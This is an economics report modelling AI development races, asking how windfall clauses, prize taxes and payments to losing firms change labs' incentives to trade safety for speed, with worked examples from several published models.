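| Race | Chance of disaster without the clause | Firm's expected payoff without it | Highest donation enmity at which firms sign |
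|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Enmity of 0.9 | 38% | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Five firms | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| μ of 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Firms in a dangerous race have little to give up. With five firms or a μ of 0.5, the limit is higher than enmity, which is still 0.5, so those firms would sign even if they liked the recipients less than they would like a rival's victory.

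Probably no company would agree to give away everything. O'Keefe and colleagues want a firm to always gain from earning more, which rules out a τ of 1. A firm that would keep nothing if it won might also decide not to build the AI, an option the model does not include.

### Signing after the leader is known

Bova and colleagues also consider a late clause, which firms negotiate once they know each other's capabilities. The leader can then look for the smallest donation that would let it take full precautions without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It finds this by setting effective enmity equal to the lead. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 and a donation enmity of 0.5,

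0.8(1 − τ) / (1 − 0.5τ) = 0.2,

which gives a τ of 0.86. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the runner-up's rises from 0.05 to 0.46. In general, the leader will accept such a clause if donation enmity is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause. Here, the limit is 0.8.

The limit for a late clause is never below 0.5, and Bova and colleagues find that it is often higher than the limit for an early one. They conclude that firms that sign early would rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead. But their formulas imply an exception. In the main example, if firms have pledged the whole prize and have a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the clause. Without the clause it would get its lead divided by 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, so it would prefer no clause if its lead is more than 0.3. When two capabilities fall at random between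 0 and 2, the chance of a lead that large is (1.7/2)², or 72%.

The conclusion does hold in dangerous races. If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the same leader would want to abandon the clause less than 1% of the time, because without it even a long lead would leave a large risk of disaster.

This helps explain a disagreement about timing. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to sign soon, because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall will find the clause more expensive. Bova and colleagues think a late clause will often be easier to negotiate, although they also see good reasons not to wait. A leader with a close rival has much to gain from a late clause, but a leader already far enough ahead to be safe would only lose money by signing one.

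### From a voluntary clause to a compulsory tax

A tax that changed the payoffs in the same way as the clause would have the same effect on safety. The results about signing would not apply to it, because a tax does not need the firms' consent.

This lets a government make the race safer in ways that the leader would reject. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, but now with a donation enmity of 0.7, giving up half the prize would raise the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.33 but lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.21. The leader would not sign a clause like that, but a government could impose a tax with the same effect. The leader would, however, prefer giving up 90% of the prize to keeping all of it, because it could then raise its safety to 0.93 and its expected payoff would be 0.34.

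Requiring consent also has an advantage, because firms negotiating a clause can look for causes they all value. A legislature has no particular reason to care what AI companies think of its spending, so a tax could have a higher donation enmity than a clause that takes the same share of the prize.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that governments might be better than a contractual clause at making firms pay, and that spending decided by democratic institutions is often more legitimate. But they see the clause as more achievable than a tax in the near term, and they worry that a firm with a windfall could lobby against any new tax. A winner could presumably also lobby to repeal an existing one, which matters because a tax improves safety only if firms expect it to survive until somebody wins.

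### Spending by a rival's government

Bova and colleagues assume that the donations are worth the same to a firm no matter who wins. That may be wrong if the winner's government spends the money. The calculations for the remaining cases are original to this report and use the payoffs from their model.

Suppose two firms in rival countries compete for a prize, and the winner pays half of it to its own government. Each firm values money spent by its own government half as much as prize money it keeps, and places no value on the other government's spending. If enmity is 0.8 before tax, winning is worth 0.75 after tax (0.5 from the money kept and 0.25 from government spending) and losing is worth 0.1, so enmity rises to 0.87. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.25 to 0.23. If the winner's government would spend the revenue on weapons aimed at the loser's country, the loser might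 value that spending at less than nothing, which would raise enmity further.

To see when revenue helps, let v be the value a firm places on the revenue if it wins itself, and u the value it places on the revenue if its rival wins. The loser's payoff divided by the winner's is

[(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τu] / [(1 − τ) + τv].

Enmity is 1 minus this ratio. Without the tax the ratio is 1 − e, so the tax lowers enmity if

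u > (1 − e) × v.

At an enmity of 0.8, national spending helps only if a firm values the rival government's spending at more than a fifth of its own government's. At an enmity of 0.2, that threshold rises to four fifths. National spending can therefore do harm more easily when enmity is low and losing is already less bad.

According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, that would own half the shares in big AI companies. A one-off tax would supply the shares. The fund's revenue could affect two rivals differently. American founders would live in the country that owned the fund whichever American company won, but the founders of a Chinese company probably would not benefit from it.

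O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to spend a windfall worldwide, since a national tax would mostly help citizens of the winner's country. In the race model, worldwide spending may also be safer. Earlier, taxing only the leader had no effect on its safety, because the firms gained nothing from the revenue. If the tax instead sends half of an American leader's prize to causes that an untaxed Chinese runner-up values half as much as its own winnings, losing is worth 0.35 to the runner-up rather than 0.2, while winning is still worth 1. The runner-up's enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.65, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

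### Payments to the losing firms

The losers would certainly value the revenue if the government gave it to them. In the invented race with payoffs of 100 for winning, 20 for losing and 0 for disaster, a 50% tax on profit above 20 raises 40 from the winner. The results depend on what happens to that money:

| Use of the revenue | Winner keeps | Each loser has | Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 |
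|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that firms do not value | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Equal payments to four losers | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Payment to a single loser | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1 |

Payments to losers work so well because they raise the loser's payoff without raising the winner's. Losers also receive no payment after a disaster, since there is no winner to tax. But with only two firms, any rate above 50% would make losing better than winning.

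*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* lists investors in all the competing firms among the possible recipients of a windfall. It suggests that paying them might reduce the incentive to race but would probably violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A legislature could avoid this problem by ordering the payments itself. It would then have to decide which companies counted as losers, and the promise of a payment might tempt more companies to enter the race.

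### Donations directed by the chief executive

The article's main objection is that a Windfall Clause could make winning more attractive to the people who run AI companies. A chief executive cannot spend donations on personal luxuries, but may care more about influencing politics or funding favourite causes than about becoming even richer. Much of the diverted money would otherwise go to a broad group of shareholders, so the clause could greatly increase the sum that one person controls.

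A commenter illustrated the argument with a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and so gets 10 out of every 100 in profit. If the company has to donate half its profit, the chief executive gets only 5 but also decides where the donated 50 goes. The donation requirement makes winning worth more to the chief executive if they value control over a donated dollar at more than ten cents of their own money.

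If control over a donated dollar is worth 50 cents to the chief executive, winning is worth 30 (5 + 25) instead of 10. If losing is worth 2 with or without the clause, the clause raises the chief executive's enmity from 0.8 to 0.93. The loser may also be worse off under the clause, because a rival then has a huge budget for causes the loser dislikes. According to the article, losing executives also often own shares in the winner through their savings, and the clause would lower the value of those shares.

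The article proposes fixing the recipients in advance. If every firm had to support the same causes, winning would give a firm no extra control over how the money is spent. The candidates include the US government, the United Nations and equal cash payments to everyone in the world, though the article says that none of its options seems ideal.

One reader asked whether oversight by the company's board would be enough. The article's author expected a board to prevent the worst abuses but to let management choose between ordinary charities, especially at technology companies where the founders have extra votes or have filled the board with friends. Another reader proposed letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives, but thought it might make little difference to shareholders who already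 gave to charity, because they could count the donations towards what they would have given anyway.

The strongest reply was that O'Keefe and colleagues never proposed giving the chief executive control. They suggest that firms might have some influence over the spending, but all three of their sketches for distributing the money rely on separate bodies. One is a fund whose managers come from different countries and cannot approve grants that mainly benefit their own. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The author answered that no company known to have made such a commitment had set up a legally binding trust, and that management would probably have a lot of say in designing one.

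Anthropic's recent plans give some support to that answer. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is set up as a company, and says this structure will let it use different forms of giving. It will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations, which avoids one of the main concerns in the article. But *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries of its wealth-sharing plans.

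The objection applies much less to a tax, because the government decides how to spend the revenue. One reader suggested paying the windfall as tax to a democratically elected world government. Under an ordinary national tax, a chief executive could regain some control if the company could deduct its donations from its taxable profit. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US law limits this deduction to 10% of a corporation's taxable income. A special tax on AI profits would need a similar limit, or the winner could avoid much of it by giving to causes its chief executive chose.

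### Investors who prefer other firms

O'Keefe and colleagues raise another objection to their own proposal. A firm that has not signed the clause can offer investors a larger share of any windfall, so it may raise money more easily. If responsible firms are more likely to sign, the clause could help their less responsible competitors win.

O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively answer that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and sell investors new shares with a stronger claim to the windfall. The new investors would then bear less of the cost, but the firm could also shrink its pledge by selling more of these shares. For example, a clause might take half the profit belonging to a firm's 100 original shares. If the firm later sells 300 exempt shares, the original shares are entitled to only a quarter of the profit, and the donation falls from half the total profit to an eighth. This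 could easily happen because AI companies need so much capital. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

Investors probably would not care much about the cost while a windfall was unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and paying $488 billion every year from then on. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million. If the windfall were certain, the same calculation would give $65 billion, which is enough to influence where people invest.

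Bova and colleagues' rule that every competitor must sign would deal with this problem among existing firms, but it would not cover a start-up that entered later. A tax would also cover a start-up in the same country. But investors could still move their money abroad, which could reduce safety by shortening the leader's lead. If a foreign runner-up paid no tax and did not value the revenue, its enmity would stay at 0.8. If it used the extra investment to cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.15, the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to 0.19.

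## When a small lead decides who wins

A race can be dangerous because the prize is large or because a tiny advantage decides the winner. In the second case, even rivals who care little about winning may take large risks. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, represents the size of the prize and the decisiveness of the race separately in one formula, which helps show when a tax on the prize would work.

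### A race with one hidden threshold

In Polborn's model, N players each develop a version of the same technology and choose x, how loosely to restrict it. For an atomic bomb, x could be the size of the explosion, and for an AI, how much the system may do on its own. If any player's x reaches an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe for everybody, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the highest x chosen.

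If there is no catastrophe, looser technology is stronger, and player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

This is Tullock's formula with α as the measure of decisiveness.

Each player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for a safe loss and π for a safe win. So π is the ratio of what winning adds to what a loser would lose in a catastrophe. In the earlier notation, π is (W − L)/(L − D) and enmity is π/(1 + π). The invented race with payoffs of 100, 20 and 0 has a π of 4.

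Polborn illustrates very low values of π with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity, which corresponds to a π of 0. According to another account Polborn cites, Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, which implies a tiny but positive π.

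### Why everyone matches the least careful player

A lab that is more restrained than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the rival's x sets the risk. It therefore loosens its restrictions until its x matches the rival's. In any equilibrium where players do not choose at random, they all pick the same x, even if some value winning a hundred times more than others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports similar behaviour among laboratory subjects, who were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so.

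Once the players are level, any of them can still go further and take the lead. The player with the highest π is the most tempted to do so, so if that player would rather stay at the common level, the others would too.

Suppose this keenest player raises x by 1%. Its chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, goes up by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth π. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls by ε percent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. If a 1% increase in x cuts the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, ε is 2. A catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus its expected winnings, π/N. It has no reason to loosen further if the gain is no larger than the loss:

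((N − 1)/N²) × α × π ≤ ε × (1 + π/N).

Dividing by the last bracket gives Polborn's condition:

((N − 1)/N²) × α × π/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε.

The left side measures the pressure to be reckless. It combines the number of players, how much a small lead decides the race, and the prize as a fraction of what the most eager player would lose in a catastrophe. The right side measures how quickly danger increases as safety gets looser.

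### Halving the prize

Polborn's model has no tax, so the tax calculations in this section are this report's own. They start with two players and a 50% tax that halves π. A tax on profit above the loser's profit would halve π, as would a flat tax if what the players fear losing in a catastrophe isn't money. If only money is at stake, a flat tax leaves π unchanged, just as it left enmity unchanged.

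With two players, the pressure is (α/4) × π/(1 + π/2). The tax lowers this pressure by 40% when π is 1 (from 0.167α to 0.1α), but by only about 2% when π is 100 (from 0.490α to 0.481α).

The tax halves the gain from recklessness in both races. But a catastrophe would also destroy the players' winnings, so the tax reduces what they stand to lose as well. When π is 100, expected winnings make up 50 of the 51 that a player would lose, so the tax nearly halves the loss too. When π is 1, they make up only 0.5 of 1.5, and the tax reduces the loss only to 1.25. When the prize is much larger than everything else a player could lose, reducing it hardly changes the trade-off.

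Polborn works through an example in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. In the safest equilibrium, that chance is then the pressure divided by 1 plus the pressure, unless the technology's maximum risk is lower. If α is 2, the results are:

| π | Fall in pressure from the tax | Chance of catastrophe | After a 50% tax | After halving α instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
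| 1 | 40% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 45.5% | 41.7% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 2% | 49.5% | 49.0% | 32.9% |

When the prize is small, a tax that halves it reduces risk about as much as halving decisiveness does. When the prize is huge, the same tax reduces risk by half a percentage point, while halving decisiveness reduces it by almost 17 points.

A π of 100 means losing is barely better than catastrophe, for example when the winner gets 101, the loser gets 1 and the victims of a catastrophe get nothing. Raising the loser's payoff to 20 would lower π to about 4 and reduce the pressure by 32%. Payments to losers can therefore reduce the pressure even where a tax on the winner has almost no effect.

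### When the firms divide the prize

If the firms share the prize according to the contest formula, as Polborn also allows, a flat tax on their shares has the same effect as before, but a progressive tax can work much better.

If a 50% tax applies to anything a firm earns above half of the total prize, two evenly matched firms owe nothing, because each earns exactly half. The government collects no revenue, and the firms have as much to lose in a catastrophe as they would without the tax. But a firm that wins a larger share keeps only half of the increase. Because the tax halves this gain without changing the loss, it cuts the pressure by 50% at any π. In the race with a π of 100, the risk falls from 49.5% to 32.9%, exactly as it would if α were halved.

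If the tax started at 60% of the prize, a firm could gain a little market share without paying the tax, so the pressure from small steps would not fall. If it started far below half, it would also reduce what the firms stood to lose.

### Tiny prizes in very decisive races

Polborn shows that for any prize above zero, there is a level of decisiveness beyond which every player abandons all restraint. Suppose two players have a π of 0.01, so that winning adds only a hundredth of what a loser would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose also that abandoning all restraint carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If decisiveness, α, is 45, a player that is 5% stronger than its rival wins 90% of the time, and both players accept the full 10% risk.

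Each competitor would rather lose for certain, with no risk of catastrophe, than accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe for an even chance at a very small prize. But leaving the race wouldn't remove the risk. UChicago Harris gives the same reason in describing a later model by Polborn and two colleagues, in which firms race despite a negative expected value because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

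A 50% tax does help here because the prize is small, and it makes a risk of 5.3% possible in equilibrium. But if α then doubled to 90, both players would be back at 10%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and *contest sensitivity* has a similar effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the AI industry, α could be low if customers are happy with the second-best model, and very high if a lead of a few weeks lets one lab automate its research before the others.

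### A tax that misses the keenest player

Only the highest π determines which levels of risk are possible in equilibrium, so taxing a lab with a lower π does not change them. Suppose α is 2 and two labs have a π of 1 and 0.2. The safest equilibrium has a 25% chance of catastrophe. A 50% tax on the second lab alone leaves that risk at 25%, while the same tax on the first lab alone lowers it to 16.7%. Taxing the first lab more than 80% cannot lower the risk below 8.3%, because the second lab then has the higher π.

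The player that most wants to win may well be the hardest to tax, because it could be in another country or mainly want power. If half of the first lab's π came from power, which a profit tax would not reduce, a 50% tax on the other half would lower π only to 0.75 and the risk only to 21.4%.

In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the runner-up's enmity determines the leader's safety, even if a third team is much keener to win. Polborn's model has no such ranking, because players who choose the same x are equally strong. The two models' results are more similar if one lab starts ahead. Suppose that the stronger of two labs wins three quarters of the time when their restrictions are equally loose, that both have a π of 1, and that α is 2. The weaker lab expects to win less, so it has less to lose and is more tempted to loosen its restrictions. Its temptation determines the risk,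 which is 23.1%. Taxing only the stronger lab therefore has no effect on the risk. A 50% tax on only the weaker lab lowers the risk to 17.6%, at which point the stronger lab's temptation determines it instead.

### Whose safety counts, and how many players

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a reckless team that loses does no harm. This assumption fits a race in which everyone else stops when the first AI arrives. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player endangers everybody even if it loses, which fits an industry where several labs keep running powerful systems side by side.

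The models also disagree about how the number of competitors affects the danger. Adding teams usually makes the 2013 race more dangerous, whereas Polborn finds that the race is most dangerous with two players if no player's π is above 1. A single developer would choose a safe level, since it wins anyway. As the number of players grows from two to three to four, the factor (N − 1)/N² falls from 1/4 to 2/9 to 3/16, because a small gain in strength is less likely to beat all the rivals at once. The harm a player suffers from a catastrophe hardly changes, since dying is just as bad for that player when there are more rivals.

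Polborn considers the limit of 1 on π mild, because almost anyone would refuse a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Most people would, but a firm that counts only money might not. If winning pays 100, losing safely pays 20 and catastrophe pays 0, such a firm would prefer the coin toss, worth 50 on average, to losing safely. In a race for a large prize, each extra player reduces everyone's expected winnings, so they have less to lose. The pressure then peaks at three players if π is 4, and at eleven if π is 100.

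Another difficulty with larger groups is that the condition on the survival elasticity rules out only small increases in x. A true equilibrium must also rule out large ones, as Polborn's full test requires. In one of Polborn's examples, α is 30 and π is 0.1, and the simple formula gives a risk of 42% for two players and 21% for ten. But in the ten-player race, a player that made its technology 10% looser would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66% while adding only two percentage points of risk, so the players would not stay at 21%. The full test gives a risk of about 34% for ten players and the same 42% for two, so the two-player race is still riskier in this example, but by much less.

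Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), finds instead that dividing an industry among more firms raises the risk, because the firms shift a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. In the 2025 model, restraint uses no resources, so this shift cannot happen. The claim that two firms are the worst number therefore seems to depend too heavily on that assumption to guide policy, especially since labs have to pay for much of their safety work.

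### Full recklessness is always possible

The percentages for Polborn's model describe the safest of several equilibria. As in the earlier two-firm example, a player that holds back alone gains no safety, so full recklessness is an equilibrium whatever the prize or tax.

In the example where risk rises in proportion to x, every level between the safest equilibrium and full recklessness is also an equilibrium. A 50% tax in a two-player race with a π of 1 makes a 16.7% risk possible, but the players can remain at 25% because neither benefits from tightening its restrictions alone. They would have to tighten them together, and the tax would not bring about an agreement to do so, though it would make one self-enforcing.

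Polborn gives two reasons to expect the safest equilibrium. If the players chose in turn and could see earlier choices, it would be the only equilibrium. Work on "weakest-link" problems, where the smallest contribution determines what the whole group gets, also suggests that players would naturally settle on it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argues that voluntary contributions fall short by much less in these problems than in ordinary ones.

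Experiments support this for pairs but not for larger groups. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* describes a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and everyone's payoff depends partly on the lowest number. Each player earns $0.90 if all choose 7 and $0.30 if all choose 1, but anyone who chooses 7 when another player chooses 1 loses $0.30. By the fifth round, 86% of 37 pairs had reached the best outcome, compared with 18% of 27 groups of three and none of the 24 groups of six or more. Of those 24 groups, 22 were at the worst outcome.

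If AI labs behaved like the experimental participants, a race between two labs might end in the safest equilibrium and a race between six in full recklessness, which is the opposite of Polborn's ranking. The participants played for small sums and could not talk to each other, so the numbers may not carry over to chief executives who meet regularly. But Weber notes that large groups struggle even when they can communicate.

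Weber found that groups starting with two players and growing gradually to twelve sometimes kept contributions high, as long as newcomers could see what the group had done before. When they could not, contributions collapsed. This suggests that a tax is more likely to help if a few labs have already settled on a careful standard that later entrants can observe.

### Other contests and other dangers

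Tullock's formula makes complete safety impossible when x can fall to zero, because a player with the slightest looseness would be certain to beat a rival with none. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the formula likewise rules out peace in models of war. If the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio, both may choose not to fight. Hirshleifer thinks a formula based on differences fits better where information is imperfect and the defeated side can keep something.

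This choice of formula can change how much a tax reduces risk. Suppose two players have a π of 1, x is itself the chance of catastrophe, and a player whose x is higher by 0.1 wins 69% of the time. Without a tax, the safest equilibrium has a 25% risk, the same as in Tullock's version with an α of 2. A 50% tax cuts that risk to zero, compared with 16.7% in Tullock's version.

Polborn also considers the case where greater strength requires costly investment. Players who value winning much less than the others might then stay behind, so a decisive race would not always lead to full recklessness. If the players were similar enough to remain level, the one who values winning most would still set the risk.

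The assumption that all the technologies share one danger threshold may matter more. It is most plausible if the labs use similar methods, so that what is safe for one is safe for all. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to deploy AI too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely correlated. If each firm in Polborn's model instead has its own independent threshold, then with a π of 1 and an α of 2, two firms each run a 25% risk, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 44%. But each firm's restraint now makes everyone safer, which gives the firms a reason to pull back from full recklessness and to respond to a tax without waiting for each other. A 50% tax lowers the combined risk to 31%, and the old level of risk is no longer an equilibrium.

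## How prize size affects speed when all firms share the risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each lab its own source of danger, as in the last version of Polborn's model, but lets the danger build up over time. A lab that goes slower gives safety research more time to work, but it loses more by waiting when the prize is bigger.

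### How a lab trades speed for safety

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among capability research, safety research and paying customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses a share x for capability research and keeps it constant throughout, and the rest goes to customers.

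A larger x shortens the takeoff, but much less than in proportion. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, and every lab's compute doubles every six months, so a slow lab reaches the later stages with more of it. With x in percent, the takeoff takes T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At a research share of 50%, T is 18 months. Halving the share to 25% raises it only to 22.1.

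Part of the hazard rate comes from using a powerful model, and it grows with every month spent at a given level of capability. The rest comes from training a stronger model, and it grows with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the normal pace multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36.

Hazards add up over the takeoff. A cumulative hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance (Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*).

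Arriving a month later gives a lab more safety knowledge at each dangerous stage, but also an extra month of exposure. Let V be the net reduction in cumulative hazard from this delay. (In the earlier tax calculations, V was an untaxed benefit of winning.) At a research share of 50%, the extra knowledge removes about 0.11 of hazard and the extra exposure adds about 0.026, so V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If every lab took the extra month, the chance of survival would rise from 25% to about 27%. V is much smaller for labs that are already slow, because they have less hazard left to remove.

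### The racing condition

If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a stake worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π (capital pi). A catastrophe at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. A lab's chance of winning the prize is

p = e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs),

where κ (kappa) measures decisiveness. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With two labs, this is the formula given earlier for a frontrunner and a laggard, with the lead measured in months. The lab's expected payoff is

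(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where r is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later.

Suppose N labs are all going at the same speed and one of them considers arriving a month sooner. Arriving sooner would make its AI more dangerous by V. But each lab is the source of only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the extra danger would reduce the lab's expected payoff by only a fraction V/N.

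In return, the lab gains r from being paid earlier. It also becomes more likely to win, by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that by the prize, Π, and dividing by the average payoff, Π/N + B, gives the gain as a fraction of what the lab already expects:

κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain together, which is not what π meant in Polborn's model. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains:

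V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's racing condition,

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right side is the smallest cut in hazard for which a lab will accept another month of delay. The first term is impatience, multiplied by N because each lab ignores the harm its hazard does to the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term is what a lab gains by taking the prize from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this because some lab wins the prize anyway.

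In the main example there are three labs, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth 3B, so π is 0.5. A month's lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the average payoff of 2B. Impatience adds 0.25%, so the month is worth 2.75% to the lab. Since the lab bears only a third of the hazard, it keeps accelerating until V reaches three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. It then puts half its compute into capability research. The takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

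A common rule sets one research share for every lab, so the labs all arrive together and none can win the prize by being faster. The best rule for the labs as a group includes the whole hazard and stops at V = r, or 0.25%. Under this rule, research falls to 0.06% of compute, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

That rule maximises the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out the value of AI to customers and any harm to people who do not own a lab. Counting deaths outside the industry would presumably justify going even slower, while counting the benefits of earlier AI would favour going faster.

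### Where the numbers come from

Several of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation that AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It offers these figures only "for the sake of example": three companies, a full-speed takeoff of a year and a half, and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, or about 40% if regulators capped the danger each company could create.

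Gan treats the 40% as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. This is a big assumption, because AI Futures Project was describing a system of risk assessments rather than a pause. The result can't be checked directly because, as the companion paper on risk ceilings acknowledges, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

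The division of compute into 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers is also the reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another of Gan's papers. The discount rate and the prize share of 0.5 are assumptions. Gan sets κ so that three racing labs would choose to spend exactly 50% of their compute on capability research. With that value, a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

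The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, not predictions. The model estimates how much the race would slow if the incentives changed.

The forecasters behind the example have since revised their views, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) they all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Gan's results depend on how long the takeoff lasts rather than when it begins. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of κ would make labs settle on a 50% research share. In that case, with κ kept at 0.075, they would put all their non-safety compute into capability research.

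### Taxing the prize

Gan's model has no tax, so the tax calculations here are original to this report. They assume that the labs place no value on the tax revenue.

A proportional tax multiplies both Π and B by 1 − t, and this factor cancels out of π. The racing condition and the labs' speed therefore stay the same, just as enmity did when a disaster left firms with nothing.

Now suppose the tax applies only to what a lab earns above B, so that it falls on the prize alone. A two-thirds tax cuts the prize from 3B to B. Then

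π = B/(B + 3B) = 0.25,

and the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 0.75% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.25, or 4.5%. Gan solves the race for a prize share of 0.25 and finds that labs put 8.4% of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is 48.7%, and the takeoff takes 29.4 months.

Gan's other results make it possible to fill in more tax rates. V depends on a lab's research share and not on why the lab chose it, so any two races with the same hurdle end at the same speed. Matching each tax to a race that Gan has already solved gives:

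| Tax on the prize | Prize share (π) | Hurdle, per month | Capability research | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 32% | 0.41 | 6.8% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 60% | 0.28 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 67% | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 49% |
| 85% | 0.13 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

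A moderate tax lowers the risk fairly little because it also shrinks what the labs would lose in a catastrophe. Taxing away the first third of the prize lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, while raising the tax from 85% to 100% lowers it by 21.

The 60% row has the same hurdle as an untaxed race between two labs because the tax offsets the effect of the third lab. In this model, adding competitors makes labs race harder. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find this, but for a different reason. With four labs and no tax, the hurdle is 10.6% and the risk is 81%. A two-thirds tax on the prize would lower the hurdle to 5.5%, which implies a risk between 53% and 66%.

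The threshold matters here too. If the two-thirds tax applied to everything above half of B, a loser would keep only 0.67B, and the winner's prize would still be worth B after tax. The prize share would fall only to 0.33 and the hurdle only to 5.8%.

Slowing down for several years may be impossible if a foreign rival would catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Gan therefore also works out the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months. This rule has a research share of 7.7%, lasts 30 months and leaves a 47% risk. Within the same limit, a two-thirds tax on the prize does nearly as well, with a delay of 11.4 months and a 49% risk. The higher tax rates in the table look much safer only because they cause delays of more than a year.

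A government would need to take the prize from all the labs, however. If it took the whole prize from only one of the three, that lab would cut its research share to 0.33%, because its condition would then be V = Nr. In a similar case in Gan, one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, but its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Taking the prize from one lab would therefore leave a risk of just under 60%, compared with 12% if all three lost it.

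### Why some danger remains without a prize

With no prize at all, the risk is 11.8%, about twice the 5.8% under the common rule. No lab can then gain by finishing ahead of the others, but each still wants its own stake sooner and counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Its hurdle is therefore 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, instead of 0.25%. A tax on the prize cannot change this hurdle, because neither the discount rate nor the number of labs depends on the prize.

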